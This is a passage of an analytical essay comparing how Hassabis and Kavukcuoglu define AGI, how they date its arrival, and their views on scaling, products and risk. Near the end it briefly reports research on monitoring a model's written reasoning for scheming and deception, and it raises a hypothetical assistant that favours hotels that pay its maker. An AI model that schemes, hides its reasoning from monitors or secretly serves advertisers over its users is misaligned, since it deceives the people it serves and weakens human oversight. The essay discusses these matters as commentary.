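There may also be no exact threshold for AGI that an exam could detect. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay that appeared on the same day as the podcast, treats general intelligence as a continuum that extends past AGI to superintelligence. But researchers can still measure a continuum, just as a thermometer can measure bathwater even though there is no exact temperature at which it becomes hot. In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed a framework for measuring progress towards AGI, based on what cognitive scientists know about human abilities. So Kavukcuoglu's claim is most plausible if it means that tests can measure a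 model's progress, but people still have to decide how much progress counts as AGI.

One objection to his standard is that people already trust machines that aren't general. Few people check a calculator's long division, and airline pilots leave much of a flight to an autopilot that can only fly. The best reply is that the standard has to be about how broadly people trust a machine. Someone who trusts a calculator with arithmetic won't ask it whether to take a job. If people let one product make decisions about their money, health and work, and those decisions kept turning out well, it would be hard to deny that the product was general.

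The condition about turning out well matters because people can also trust a fluent chatbot that doesn't deserve it. But if only deserved trust counts, somebody has to check that the product deserves it, which seems to require benchmarks again. Kavukcuoglu could answer that a track record is different from a benchmark. People may start with a doctor's exam results, but they learn to rely on her by seeing how her patients do.

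A statistical argument supports this answer, although published accounts don't attribute it to him. If a system makes n independent decisions without a serious error, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below roughly 3/n. A perfect score on a 500-question benchmark is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to 0.6%, or one in 167. At 20 decisions a day, that could mean a serious mistake about every eight days. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 decisions without a serious error, which is far more than most benchmarks contain but easy for a popular product to accumulate. However, the calculation assumes that future decisions resemble past ones and that somebody notices the errors, which might take 30 years in the case of bad pension advice.

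The opposite case is harder for Kavukcuoglu. People might still distrust a system with every human ability because of a scandal, or because they had good reason to doubt its goals. It would be odd to say that it wasn't AGI until people trusted it. He could reply that broad, deserved trust is enough to show that AGI has arrived, while a lack of trust shows nothing either way. That seems right, but it makes trust a late signal. A government that wants a warning before AGI arrives needs to know what a system can do, whether or not anyone relies on it yet.

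### Hassabis's standard

Hassabis does have a benchmark for AGI, which is the ability to invent new hypotheses. In January 2025 he told Big Technology that he had always used this test and that the ability was clearly missing. *Google DeepMind CEO*, heise online's report on an interview with Big Technology, connects the test with Einstein.

Inventing a theory is different from solving a problem someone else has set. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and some of them looked for an undiscovered planet that would explain it. Einstein instead developed a new theory of gravity. One test of whether an AI could do this would be to train it only on texts written before 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be impressive, but failure would be harder to interpret, because far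 less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, and the model might have had too little to learn from.

His standard also requires consistency. He told Big Technology that models were very strong at some things but "surprisingly weak and flawed" at others, and that AGI should behave robustly across all cognitive tasks. A model could therefore pass the Einstein test and still fall short of AGI if it planned train journeys badly.

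His list of what is missing has changed over time:

- In January 2025 it included reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. (Hierarchical planning means breaking a large goal into smaller ones, and those into steps, as someone does when organising a wedding.)

- At Davos in January 2026 he told Big Technology that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". He also wanted better memory and more efficient use of the context window, the limited amount of text and other material that a model can consider at once.

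- In the interview that StationLM's *How to Build the Future* transcribes, he named continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory, and said he thought AGI would need all of them.

Hassabis's list no longer includes reasoning in general, only long-term reasoning, which fits the progress that models made in those months. Memory has stayed on the list throughout, and continual learning has been added. Perhaps Hassabis had always thought continual learning was necessary and hadn't mentioned it, or perhaps the gap became more obvious once models could reason well. If new gaps keep appearing as old ones close, the length of the list isn't a good guide to how much work is left.

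### Whether people would pass

Very few people invent a scientific theory, and most physicists never do. If a competent nurse or accountant would fail the Einstein test, it seems to require more than general intelligence.

Hassabis's best reply is that he is comparing AI with what human brains can do, and some human brains have done this. DeepMind defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026), which relayed a *Financial Times* interview with the laboratory's co-founder Shane Legg. One person has time to develop only a few of those abilities, but a model can do physics in one conversation and accounting in the next. It is also reasonable to compare a system that might do a whole profession's work with everyone in that profession, including its best members.

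Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) take the comparison with groups further in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, arguing that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. Even Einstein needed Marcel Grossmann to show him the geometry for general relativity. On this view, it may be a mistake to ask whether any single model passes.

Legg answers the objection with two standards. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can, from full AGI, which can also do what exceptional people achieve. The nurse and the accountant would meet the minimal standard. Hassabis's standard is close to full AGI, so he is forecasting something harder to achieve than what many people mean by AGI.

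### The dates

In January 2025 Hassabis told Big Technology that AGI was "probably a handful of years away". At I/O that May, when Kantrowitz asked whether it would come before or after 2030, Sergey Brin said before and Hassabis said just after. Fast Company Middle East quotes him as expecting it in 2030, give or take a year, and StationLM's transcript gives his timeline as "like 2030". In that transcript, he also advises founders starting work on a deep technology today to plan for AGI to appear halfway through. By 24 June 2026, according to the Israeli news site Ynet, he expected human-level AI by the end of the decade.

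The exception is heise online's report that he expects AGI in five to ten years at the earliest, which would mean between about 2030 and the mid-2030s. The other forecasts stay close to 2030, so the predicted wait has shortened as the years pass. This is some evidence that he has a particular date in mind, since people who are only being optimistic tend to keep AGI the same number of years away.

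Still, a range of plus or minus one year is very narrow for something that depends on unsolved research problems. If AGI requires solving three independent problems, researchers need about a 79% chance of solving each by a given date to have a 50% chance of solving all three (0.79³ ≈ 0.5). For a 90% chance overall, they need about 97% on each. The problems probably aren't independent, because a breakthrough in memory might also help with continual learning, which would lower these figures. But Hassabis must be fairly confident about every item on his list if he is confident about 2030.

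Ynet also reports that he expects taste, creativity and the ability to connect different fields to be people's great advantage once AI reaches their level. This is hard to reconcile with his definition, because a system with all human cognitive abilities would be creative too. He may be describing the years just before AGI, or "human-level" in that interview may mean something weaker than the Einstein standard. If it is weaker, the June forecast isn't quite comparable with the earlier ones.

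In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and its consequences. Its leaders, Hassabis, Legg and Google senior vice president James Manyika, introduce it on its home page with the words "As we near AGI", which don't specify a year. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the message as AGI being close. In the interview that iFeng relays, Legg kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. He rejected claims by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AGI had already arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has defined AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work, and Legg didn't think Astra met even that standard.

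| Person | What they mean by AGI | When |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman and Huang | Their own standards, with GPT-6 Astra as the evidence | Already here |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Legg | Full AGI | Within ten years of December 2025 |
| Hassabis | All human cognitive abilities, used consistently | About 2030 |
| Kavukcuoglu | Everyday products that people trust with decisions | No year given |

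Much of the disagreement in the table comes from the different definitions of AGI in the middle column. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI was once a term for technical papers and that its meaning has shifted. Even where their standards are similar, Legg and Hassabis differ a little on timing, since Legg allows until late 2035 for full AGI.

Kavukcuoglu gives no year or range for AGI in the published transcripts and reports of his interviews, though he may have named a year in a recording without any report mentioning it. The closest he comes is saying in November 2025 that AGI was still distant. His interview with The Information covered autonomous systems, but a system can be autonomous without being general, as a driverless car is. Hassabis's forecast of 2030 isn't a reliable guide to Kavukcuoglu's view, because even Hassabis and Legg, who founded the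 same laboratory, give different forecasts. Kavukcuoglu's standard also makes a date harder to predict, because it depends on how many people trust the models as well as on what the models can do.

### Scaling, products and risk

The two men are closest on scaling. In December 2025 Hassabis told Fry, in a conversation that Versolexis transcribes, that about half of DeepMind's effort went into scaling and half into innovation, and that he bet AGI would need both. A few weeks earlier Kavukcuoglu had warned against expecting breakthroughs from scaling alone. He was then the laboratory's chief technology officer, so the split that Hassabis described was partly his own work. (Hassabis's figure doesn't show how much effort goes into research outside Gemini, because innovation includes new ideas for Gemini itself.)

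Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu share a goal for products but differ about why it matters. According to Stellar Moments' summary of an interview after the launch of Gemini 3, Hassabis wants a universal digital assistant, which he thinks could finally give people a reason to wear smart glasses. Kavukcuoglu thinks products are also how Google learns to build AGI, and that people's trust in them is the sign that it has succeeded.

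Hassabis has considered conflicts of interest, a part of trust that Kavukcuoglu's reported remarks leave out. Asked about advertising in Gemini, he said Google had "no current plans" for it. According to Stellar Moments, he reasons that an assistant should act in its user's interests and that advertising creates a conflict. An assistant could be very good at choosing hotels and still favour the ones that pay Google. Nobody should leave such decisions to it, however well it scores, and its track record might not reveal the problem because the hotels would still be good. Google makes most of its money from advertising, so this could become a serious difficulty for Kavukcuoglu's standard.

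Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu differ most in how they talk about risk. Hassabis talks about what AGI will do to the world. He called for "urgent action" in the "precious window before AGI arrives", in the words of TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, and he told a World Economic Forum podcast that what follows AGI would be "uncharted". Essays from the institute he helps to lead address similar topics, including one by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas that evaluates eleven policies for handling economic disruption. Kavukcuoglu's reported comments are mostly about how Google runs its own systems, such as keeping people in charge of self-improving AI.

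That could be because he worries less, but the laboratory's practice matches the institute's arguments on at least one subject. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers must preserve the ability to read a model's reasoning, because people can monitor it for scheming and deception. Kavukcuoglu's laboratory tries to do this by not rewarding the written reasoning during training. According to iFeng, Shah and Dragan also saw a worrying decline in the transparency of Astra's reasoning and warned that competition could weaken companies' incentive to improve it.

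The two jobs conflict over competition. Manyika said at the launch that the only AI race Google wants to run is the race to get the technology right. Kavukcuoglu's laboratory released new models in quick succession for much of the autumn. Legg thought it was worth considering a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the release of frontier models without stopping research. Kavukcuoglu would have to carry out such a slowdown at Google, but he doesn't give a view on it in his reported remarks.

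### One programme or a disagreement

Most of these differences are what one would expect from two people with different jobs in the same programme. Hassabis, as chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, can spend an interview on Einstein and the future of society. Kavukcuoglu has to ship Gemini, so he gets asked about products and has good reasons to avoid naming a year that customers and shareholders would hold him to. Their standards for AGI also overlap more than they seem to. Hassabis wants consistent performance across all tasks, which people would need from a machine before they could sensibly leave a wide range of decisions to it.

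The two standards don't fully overlap. If hundreds of millions of people in 2029 rightly trusted an assistant with their finances, travel and routine medical questions, but it had never produced an important new idea, Kavukcuoglu could say that AGI had begun, and Hassabis would have to say that it hadn't. If a model discovered a new theory of gravity in a laboratory but was too expensive and erratic for anyone to use at home, it would meet Hassabis's benchmark for invention but not his demand for consistency, and it would hardly count by Kavukcuoglu's standard.

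Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis probably disagree about what counts as AGI, but there is little sign that they disagree about how to build it. For now the disagreement has few practical consequences, because better memory and continual learning would help both an AI assistant and an AI scientist. It would matter more if Kavukcuoglu had to choose between using Google's chips to make a product more dependable and using them for a model that might make discoveries.
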